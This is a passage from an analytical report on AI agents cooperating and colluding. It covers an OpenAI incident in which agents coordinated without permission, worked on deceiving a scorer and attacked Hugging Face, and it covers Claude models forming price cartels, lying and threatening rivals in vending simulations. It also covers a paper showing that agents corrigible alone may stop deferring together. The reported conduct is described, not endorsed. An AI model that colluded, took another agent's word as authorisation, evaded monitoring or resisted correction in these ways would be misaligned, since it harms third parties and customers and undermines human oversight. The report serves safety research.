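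If the copy trained alone had a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and the copy trained in groups had 0.7, 16 agents would produce 4 times as much as a single agent with the first copy and 7 times as much with the second. That gap should be visible without running thousands of agents. The runs with one agent matter too, because a model can get better at working with others while getting worse at working alone. If group training also lowered $A$ by a fifth in this example, four agents trained in groups would produce only about 6 per cent more than four trained alone, and a single agent would produce 20 per cent less.

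## Unauthorised cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together although the company meant each of them to work alone. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. This was unauthorised coordination and also collusion, because the agents pursued their goals at another company's expense. OpenAI attributes the cooperation partly to its multi-agent training. If that is right, the agents learned to cooperate on tasks where it was useful and kept doing so when they were meant to work alone.

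*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' step-by-step reasoning. Their counts are best taken as estimates because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of this material. They warn that it made mistakes, and it was also one of the two models in the incident.

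The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, but an average agent might have been less willing, because those on the board were a selected group.

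### How the agents divided the work

Nobody gave the agents roles, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some looked for security flaws, some for login details, and others handled communication. One agent became the main coordinator before the attack. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received jobs that came from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents that had passed on part of their own work. It had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, which gave it a file of notes because the new coordinator had more computation left.

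The agents also developed rules for shared resources. A job could have an owner, and an agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to stop a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate with a spare copy hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace it. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination covers this sort of dependency, and the agents handled it without the numbered slots that Park and colleagues' software had to supply.

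At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and the main coordinator complained of too much duplicated effort. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which gave them an advantage over most new teams. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages at once, even when an outsider would have needed much more context.

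The group reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran, but it didn't achieve its main aim. Within hours, agents had worked out the flags by a forbidden route. They believed the scorer would also check how each agent had found its flag, so they didn't rely on these flags and spent days looking for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so this extra work, though fairly well organised, did nothing for their scores.

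### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could teach the group about the scoring but would probably make the agent that ran them fail. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computation left and asked them to volunteer. One agent agreed, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but later tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have then run the experiment.

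These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem, because many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing by seeing a flag they hadn't obtained in the permitted way. Agents with more to lose sometimes refused. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it estimated that the experiment had a less than 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20 per cent chance of harming its own task.

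Still, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that agents tried to benefit from the group without contributing. Agents shared discoveries that were of no further use to them, and several passed on their notes as their own runs were ending. The reasons that agents gave for joining the attack look more self-interested. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

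| Motive for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

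The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with their own tasks, and wanting to help others was a common but secondary reason.

### A "GO" from another agent

One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that its user had not asked for this and that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. The second agent was another test-taker that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and it had no authority to approve the action.

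After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A signature could prove which agent had written "GO", but not that the agent was authorised to write it.

The agents' deference to one another could also restrain the group. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the others to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the plan because it thought the email would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

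Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes two that saw the attack on the board, called it unethical or plainly an intrusion, and left. Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found only three to six cases of an agent considering alerting a person, and none of an agent trying to. Agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it.

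### OpenAI's explanation, step by step

OpenAI's explanation has four steps:

1. OpenAI trained its models to collaborate through an approved tool, in tasks where collaboration helped.
2. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to collaborate. OpenAI believes that they were generalising from their training with it.
3. Training reinforced this behaviour.
4. The behaviour appeared again in the July evaluation, where agents had separate tasks and no permission to communicate.

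The first step is well supported, since OpenAI knows how it trained its models. The company intends its agents to stay isolated in most training and evaluation tasks, and it turns on multi-agent features for only a fraction of those tasks.

For the second step, OpenAI searched the agents' recorded reasoning. It found that the behaviour often began when an agent left a note for itself to use later, and other agents found the note and realised they could answer. In one training run on 12 May, an agent left a message asking whether anyone had a missing file, though it doubted that this would work. These records are good evidence that the agents collaborated, but weaker evidence of what caused it, because an agent that has read a great deal of human writing might ask for help in this way without any multi-agent training.

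The evidence for the third step comes from one training run that contributed to the research model. During the run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Both can happen because serious cases can become a larger share of the total. For example, if the overall rate stayed at one attempt in 1,000 while the serious share grew from 2 to 20 per cent, serious cases would become ten times as common.

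The flat rate suggests that the tendency to communicate was already present when the run began. It could have come from other training, as OpenAI claims, or from ordinary text. The rise in serious cases suggests that training favoured exchanges that helped agents get answers, but agents becoming more capable or having more useful information to share over time could also explain it. A single run isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

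It is also unclear what the reward would teach. OpenAI hasn't published the details, but suppose that each agent earned reward only for its own task, under a method like GRPO. An agent that found an answer in another agent's note and then succeeded would become more likely to look for notes. The agent that wrote the note would become more likely to write notes only if its own attempt also did better than average. This training should therefore teach agents to ask for and use answers more readily than to share them. Agents might still learn to share answers as part of a trade. In OpenAI's illustration of the messages it saw, an agent offers the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another.

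Free help and self-sacrifice are harder to explain this way. An agent rewarded for a group's result could learn to help a teammate even when its own part suffers, so these behaviours fit multi-agent training better than training that rewards solo work. But general training to be helpful could also produce them, and many of the volunteers thought they had nothing left to lose.

The fourth step is well supported. OpenAI cleared the improvised message board in early July, when it rebuilt the affected service. On 8 July, agents in the new evaluation set up two more, about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first, so the behaviour didn't depend on surviving messages. However, the research model had trained while agents were using the original board and may have learned the habit directly from that practice. In that case, steps three and four could be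 true even if the approved tool played no part.

### Cheating, persistence and impossible tasks

OpenAI presents multi-agent training as one of several causes. It also blames reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend, and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. It identifies a fourth pattern, in which agents adopted goals from one another.

Impossible tasks clearly mattered. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Per task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

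$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The agent that started the main board asked for help only after concluding that its own task was impossible. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when it allowed them more reasoning, which gave them more time to get stuck and explore.

Reward hacking could explain much of the rest. In training, OpenAI saw agents increasingly search their environments for hidden files and other shortcuts. Getting an answer from another agent is also a shortcut, so the rise in serious communication may have been part of a general rise in cheating.

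These causes explain why agents wanted help better than they explain why agents gave it. A persistent agent with an impossible task could have cheated alone, or read the board without adding anything. The lack of free-riding suggests that something else encouraged cooperation, whether multi-agent training, general helpfulness or an expectation that others would help in return. Most plausibly, impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help, persistence gave them time to find it, and a habit of cooperation made the group much more effective once they had found each other.

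The setting also mattered, as OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards and instructions it uses in its products. When it later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The later test didn't measure cooperation separately, but it makes it less likely that the models would attack this way in every setting.

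OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had no multi-agent training, so it hasn't tested its central claim directly. Outsiders can't run the comparison on the research model itself because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the model's weights. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. One researcher told them that training in collaboration might explain why agents treated requests from peers as instructions.

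A laboratory could still test the claim on two copies of a new model, one trained partly in groups and the other trained alone on the same tasks. It would put each copy in a secure environment with a harmless notice board and both possible and impossible tasks. If OpenAI is right, the copy with multi-agent training should communicate more on both kinds of task. The laboratory should count requests for help separately from offers, because impossible tasks might increase requests from both copies, while multi-agent training might mainly increase offers.

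### Collaboration or obedience

The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that OpenAI believes sub-agent training played an important role in making agents defer to each other. OpenAI's written explanation, however, is about collaboration in general and doesn't trace the agents' obedience to the sub-agent role. OpenAI says there that agents learned to communicate from tasks in which working with others was beneficial, and says about deference only that the agents were not discerning enough about whom they worked with. The foundation's article appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report and draws on a talk that OpenAI researchers gave on 5 August, which may account for the difference.

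Each version explains part of what happened. A model that had learned to obey an orchestrator might well accept assignments from a stranger, wait when told to "HOLD", and treat "GO" as permission. But obedience doesn't explain why the first agents asked for help before anyone was giving orders, or why others volunteered what they knew. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis joined partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Agents also ignored instructions, bargained and delayed. OpenAI's models learn to start sub-agents as well as to collaborate with them. The main coordinator's decision to delegate looks more like an orchestrator's behaviour than a sub-agent's.

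The distinction affects what developers should change. If the main problem was obedience, a model might need to learn which agents have authority to instruct it, but it could still share information freely. If the problem was a general readiness to collaborate, the model would also need to recognise when to work alone, even if a peer asks politely and offers something useful in return.

### Mythos 5 and the missing training record

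Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated in this way. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on cybersecurity tests of the model. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The foundation considers this less serious than the OpenAI case. Using an account that another agent left behind isn't necessarily cooperation, since an agent might use whatever it found. Messages that agents left on purpose for later runs would be stronger evidence of cooperation.

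Knowing how Anthropic trains its models would help to interpret the result. The foundation thinks Anthropic probably trains them as sub-agents, much as OpenAI does, but this is unconfirmed. If it does, a second company's models behaved similarly after similar training, which would make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. That wouldn't prove the explanation, because both companies also use reinforcement learning heavily to train their models on difficult tasks, and this could be the cause instead.

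If Anthropic gave Mythos 5 no multi-agent training, the result would show that agents can learn to coordinate across separate runs through incidental transfer alone, though OpenAI could still be right about its own models. The foundation regards sub-agent training as the less worrying explanation. If models instead learn from ordinary reinforcement learning that other agents are useful, a developer that had never trained two agents together could still find them cooperating against its wishes.

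## Price-fixing and other collusion between agents

Two agents that run rival shops might agree by email to share a delivery van, which would save them both money and cost their customers nothing. They might also agree to raise their prices, so that both earn more because their customers pay more. Both deals take much the same skills, such as making an offer, dividing something up and keeping a promise. The second deal is collusion because the agents, or the goals they pursue, gain at someone else's expense. In price-fixing the loser is usually the customer, while in the Hugging Face incident it was a company that had no part in the test.

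Sellers collude explicitly when they tell each other what they will charge, or agree which products or customers each of them will take. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high without any agreement, because it expects the others to do the same and to start a price war if it charges less. Customers can lose just as much either way, but tacit collusion is harder to recognise, because sellers in a competitive market also tend to charge the same price. American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, so purely tacit collusion is often legal.

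### The Bertrand game and the profit-gain index

Economists often study collusion with the Bertrand game, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Several sellers offer the same product and choose their prices at the same time, and buyers go to whoever is cheapest. Suppose each unit costs a seller 10, and buyers want $30 - p$ units at a price of $p$. The sellers' combined profit is

$$\pi(p) = (p-10)(30-p)$$

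As long as the price is above 10, a seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Competition therefore pushes the price down to 10, where profit is zero. A monopolist would charge 20, sell 10 units and make 100. The profit-gain index measures how far the sellers have moved from the competitive profit $\pi_C$ towards the monopoly profit $\pi_M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_C}{\pi_M - \pi_C}$$

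At a price of 16, the sellers sell 14 units and make 6 × 14 = 84, so the index is (84 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 0.84. The last column below shows the buyers' surplus, which is the most they would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay.

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Profit-gain index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 13 | 17 | 51 | 0.51 | 144.5 |
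| 16 | 14 | 84 | 0.84 | 98 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 24 | 6 | 84 | 0.84 | 18 |

When the price rises from 10 to 16, buyers lose 102. Sellers gain 84 of this, and the other 18 is lost because some people who would have paid more than the product costs to make now go without it. The index can mislead on its own because it is the same at a price of 24 as at 16, even though buyers at 24 keep less than a fifth of the surplus they have at 16. Researchers therefore need to report prices as well as profits.

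A high index also doesn't show why prices are high, since the sellers may simply not have noticed that they could undercut each other. Collusion between profit-seeking sellers needs some reason not to undercut. Suppose two sellers both charge 16 and earn 42 each per round. One of them could cut its price by a penny and earn almost 84 once, but if the other then charged 10 in every later round, neither would earn anything again. Let $\delta$ be the value of the next round's profit relative to this round's. Holding the price is worthwhile if

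$$\frac{42}{1-\delta} \ge 84, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For $n$ sellers the condition becomes $\delta \ge 1 - 1/n$, which is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Larger groups should find collusion harder, because each member has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by cheating. The threat of punishment also depends on the game continuing. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish a seller that cheats in it, so strictly rational sellers would expect the agreement to fail from the first round.

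### Collusion without messages

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each program kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated its estimate using the resulting profit. The programs could not send messages, and their designers had not told them to collude. After a very large number of rounds, pairs of programs typically reached a profit index between 0.7 and 0.9, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

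The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. This is better evidence of collusion than the high price alone, because it shows that each program had learned to punish undercutting.

These programs learned side by side, but each earned reward only for its own profit, so this wasn't explicit multi-agent training. They still learned to cooperate because high prices increased each program's own profit.

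The collusion these programs learned didn't transfer well. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested programs that had learned to collude outside the environment in which they had trained. Collusion broke down and prices moved towards the competitive level, although the programs could learn to collude again with further training. The Hanabi agents similarly did well with their training partners but badly with strangers. The finding also suggested that a company would be unlikely to reproduce the original result by accident in a real market, where it can't run very many practice rounds against the same rival.

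Language models can keep prices high without first practicing against each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models such as GPT-4 set prices and let them read the results of earlier rounds. The agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, and nobody had trained them in the game or told them to collude, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt had a large effect on how high the prices went. The researchers also found signs that the agents avoided cutting prices in order to avoid price wars. A language model can learn about price wars from ordinary text, whereas the simpler programs had to learn about them by trial and error.

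### Anthropic's pricing game

In 2026 Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave the agents a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

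The offer to divide the niches shows how close collusion is to ordinary teamwork. Dividing a program's files among coding agents keeps them from getting in each other's way. Dividing a market among sellers does the same, but it removes competition that benefits customers. It is less clear how well these agreements held, because Anthropic published neither the floors nor the profits. In the example above, a floor of 11 would give an index of only 0.19, while a floor of 16 would give 0.84. Anthropic also didn't separate the results of small groups from those of large ones, so the game doesn't test the prediction that eight sellers will find collusion harder than three.

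After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the matching alone doesn't establish collusion. Sellers that all charged the competitive price would also match to the penny, with an index of zero. Copies of one model may also choose the same price only because they reason in the same way, as Anthropic's other group experiments suggest. To help settle the question, researchers could force one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, and see whether the others punish it. They could also replace some of the copies with another company's model and see whether the prices still match.

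### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Most of the recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they run businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The model must find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so it resembles a Bertrand game with many other business tasks added.

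Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena, as Futurism reported in February 2026. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic quotes a message from Opus 4.6 to another player. The model wrote that it and a seller called Owen Johnson were coordinating prices "to avoid a race to the bottom", at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It asked the recipient to charge about the same. This was explicit collusion, and the model was recruiting a new member. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds.

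According to Anthropic, an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded a competitor to buy its stock from the model, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Only the model wanted this arrangement. The competitor lost its freedom to set prices, and customers would also be worse off if those prices rose.

The agents' instructions encouraged some of this behaviour. Anthropic pointed out that the Vending-Bench 2 prompt told models to "do what it takes" to maximise profits and that their bank balance was all that counted. Anthropic wasn't certain how much this wording mattered, but it warned developers to be more careful with such prompts for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models. In the Arena test of Mythos Preview, the prompt said that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year.

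The Arena prompt doesn't clearly favour cartels, though, because each agent's instruction was to maximise its profits relative to its rivals'. If two equal sellers raise their prices together, both earn more, but neither gains an advantage over the other. An agent that followed the instruction literally would have a reason to propose a minimum price and then sell below it. The agents' willingness to keep prices up may therefore come partly from habits they already had before the game, such as a general preference for deals that benefit everyone involved.

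### What changed in Opus 4.8

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests training as an explanation, reporting that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. It also reports that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed this and other business training for Claude Opus 4.8. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that a particular kind of training causes collusion.

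Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. The passage does not mention cartels. It also says that Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning behaviours described in other recent system cards. The card for Opus 4.6 had listed price collusion among those behaviours, so a reader could easily conclude that the collusion had stopped.

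Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), dated the same day as the system card, reports that the model still formed price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs saw agreements to fix prices and to divide the market. Earlier models had also lied about refunds and used supplies to control a competitor, but Andon Labs found neither behavior in Opus 4.8. The foundation's report is therefore right about the refunds but wrong about the cartels. It also understates the threats, because Opus 4.8 frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed price.

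In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion. It decided that the simulation allowed "tacit price coordination", agreed to a rival's proposal by email, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. The term "tacit" understated what the model did, because an agreement made by email is explicit. The model later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly".

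That percentage increase alone doesn't show how much the cartel gained, because the gain also depends on the starting price. With the costs and demand used above, raising the price by 34 per cent from 10 takes the index from 0 to 0.56, while the same percentage increase from 15 takes it only from 0.75 to about 1.

### How strong the evidence about training is

The timing suggests at most that the training made cartels more common, not that it created them. Opus 4.6 was already fixing prices in February 2026, before Opus 4.7 existed, and Opus 4.8 still fixed prices after the training was removed. Anthropic may have used similar training for Opus 4.6, but that model's system card points to the prompt and doesn't name a cause in training.

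Even that is uncertain, because Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business. At the highest reasoning effort, it finished Vending-Bench 2 with an average of $2,992, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic links these weaknesses to the missing training. A model that negotiates badly may form fewer cartels even if it is just as willing to collude.

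Removing the training probably doesn't explain the whole decline in business performance. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the software had to condense the model's record of events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the model lose information. At a lower reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787, closer to Opus 4.7's $7,971. Any comparison between the two models therefore mixes the effects of the removed training, the amount of reasoning and whatever else Anthropic changed.

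Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, seemingly because it feared the consequences. In one refusal, it reasoned that raising prices with a rival was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had instead refused because it considered ethics more important than short-term gains. An agent that refuses only when it expects punishment might collude whenever it believes nobody is watching, so a lower rate of cartels in a test may be weak evidence of how it would behave without supervision.

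The pattern is less clear with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in other business simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10 per cent of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make a deal. But the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than twice as high, which implies that it sent more than 12 times as many emails about coordination.

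In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids behaviour that is easy to detect more than behaviour that does the most harm. If so, price-fixing would be a particularly difficult case, since sellers can disguise it as ordinary business.

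Both models also identified their environment as a simulation at least some of the time. Fable 5 used this as a reason not to pay customers, who were "part of the simulation anyway". A model might be more careful where real people would lose money, so we can't use the rate of cartels in Vending-Bench to estimate the rate in real markets. The results do show that the models can form cartels and that their training doesn't reliably stop them when the instructions reward profit alone.

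To find out whether the business training caused collusion, Anthropic would need to compare two copies of the same model that differ only in that training. It would also need to describe the training more fully, because "robustness against adversarial agents" could mean practice against scripted swindlers, fixed models or sellers that were also learning. The model would not necessarily earn reward for a joint result in any of these cases. If such training does promote cartels, it would do so by teaching the model to pursue its own profit among other agents rather than to be a good teammate.

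### Cartels between different models

Copies of one model share habits that should help them agree on a price and keep to it. Arena runs with models from several companies test whether models still collude without that advantage.

In five Arena runs in June 2026, Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last of the three.

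One seller that refuses to join a cartel can ruin it when customers buy from the cheapest machine. Suppose two of three sellers agree to charge 16 and the third charges 15.99. The third makes nearly all of the 84 in profit, and the other two make nothing. Refusing is then both profitable and ethical, so we can't tell from GPT-5.5's refusals whether profit or ethics led to them. Real customers, and perhaps some of the simulated ones, don't always choose the cheapest product, which would weaken this effect but not remove it.

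A later Arena test, which became public in August, put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models exchanged emails under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. If the prompt was the same as in the Mythos Preview test, undercutting the others in this way is what an agent with a relative goal should do.

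Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it proposed or joined several schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. These are totals, not rates, so Opus 5 may have broken more truces partly because it made more of them. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements, but it later moved towards similar arrangements, including proposals to split up the products or set price floors.

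Models from different companies can therefore start a cartel without having trained together. They seem to be worse at maintaining one, as theory predicts for sellers with a fixed end date and a reason to get ahead of each other. An unstable cartel is better for customers than a stable one, but these cartels were unstable because the agents were willing to cheat, and developers would hardly want to rely on that for safety.

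### Whether collusion requires training together

Collusion doesn't require explicit multi-agent training. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied learned in the same market, but none of them earned a joint reward. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested hadn't practised the game, and one of them, GPT-4, came out in 2023, long before OpenAI described training its models to work with other agents. Anthropic's agents agreed on price floors within three rounds, but their training may have included work with other agents.

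Joint training may still make collusion more likely or more stable. A model that has learned to keep promises to its teammates might also keep promises to fellow cartel members, which the agents in the August test often failed to do. None of the pricing experiments compares models with and without a team reward, so they can't show whether this happens. OpenAI's models have shown no sign of it so far. The company trains its frontier models to collaborate, yet GPT-5.5 refused every proposal in five runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut a price it had suggested itself. However, these are few observations, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of this training each model received.

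The agents' instructions and market may matter more than how the agents learned to coordinate. In the cases described here, the agents had a goal that rewarded profit, met the same rivals repeatedly and could see their rivals' prices. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, changing the prompt substantially changed prices. Removing a whole category of training from Opus 4.8 reduced price-fixing but did not end it.

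## How training choices affect safe cooperation

The rewards used to train an agent for its task also affect how it treats other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that each way of rewarding a group has its own hazard, so a developer who avoids one may face another. Much of this argument is based on reasoning about incentives, and only some of it has experimental support.

### What each reward may teach

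If every agent earns the team's score, training rewards agents for helping their peers and for doing what those peers ask. When all the peers in training are genuine teammates, trusting them does little to lower an agent's score, so the agent never learns when to refuse. Limits on tokens or turns create a second risk by favouring short messages that teammates understand but human monitors may not. The Hugging Face agents deferred to strangers and wrote such messages, although OpenAI hasn't shown that multi-agent training caused this.

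Rewarding agents for their individual contributions gives each one a reason to look useful. Suppose three agents do equal work and share a reward of 1 in proportion to the contribution a judge sees. If one persuades the judge that it did half the work, its share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the others' shares fall to 1/4 each, though the team has achieved nothing more. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects free-riding and false claims of credit, and suggests that research agents might disguise their best ideas so that others can't take them. It cites no experiment in which this happened. LEAD-RL's judge makes false claims harder by checking the evidence, but a sub-agent can still escape blame for a team's failure by writing a report that only looks helpful.

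Competitive rewards may teach agents to threaten and exploit each other, as some did in Vending-Bench Arena, although their prompts also encouraged this. The foundation warns that an agent trained not to let rivals talk it out of its goal may also resist a person who tries to correct it. Developers can add a grader that penalises bad behaviour, but if the behaviour still raises reward, training will also favour versions the grader misses.

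When coordination transfers incidentally from other training, nobody chooses how a model will treat other agents. Its habits come from human writing and solo training, and a developer that tests the model alone may never see them. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, for example, Opus 4.6 planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. A test with only one agent couldn't have revealed this behavior because there would have been no rival to deceive. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the model had trained with other agents, so the behavior may not have come entirely from transfer.

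### Agents that accept correction only when alone

Good individual dispositions don't guarantee that a group will be safe. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they are together.

They start with a single agent that can act at once, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Its action is worth $u$, and switching off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know $u$, but its estimate follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The person knows $u$ but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

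$$\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. At $\beta = 1$, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time and a harmful one worth −1 about 27 per cent of the time. The agent prefers to wait if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

It therefore defers when it is unsure, and stops deferring when it is confident or thinks the person unreliable.

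In the paper's main example, a marketing manager oversees two agents that each control an advertising campaign. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them and earns $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with $\sigma = \beta = 1$. Each agent would wait if it were alone, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. The table shows what each agent expects when both are present, with agent 1's figure first.

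| Agent 1's choice | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Switch off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents expect to do much better if they both wait than if they both act. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 gains slightly by acting (0.41 instead of 0.39), and agent 2 then does better by acting too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both acting is the only pair of choices where neither agent would do better by changing only its own choice. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

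The decision depends on how much an agent's action adds to what the other is doing. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's campaign changes the profit by

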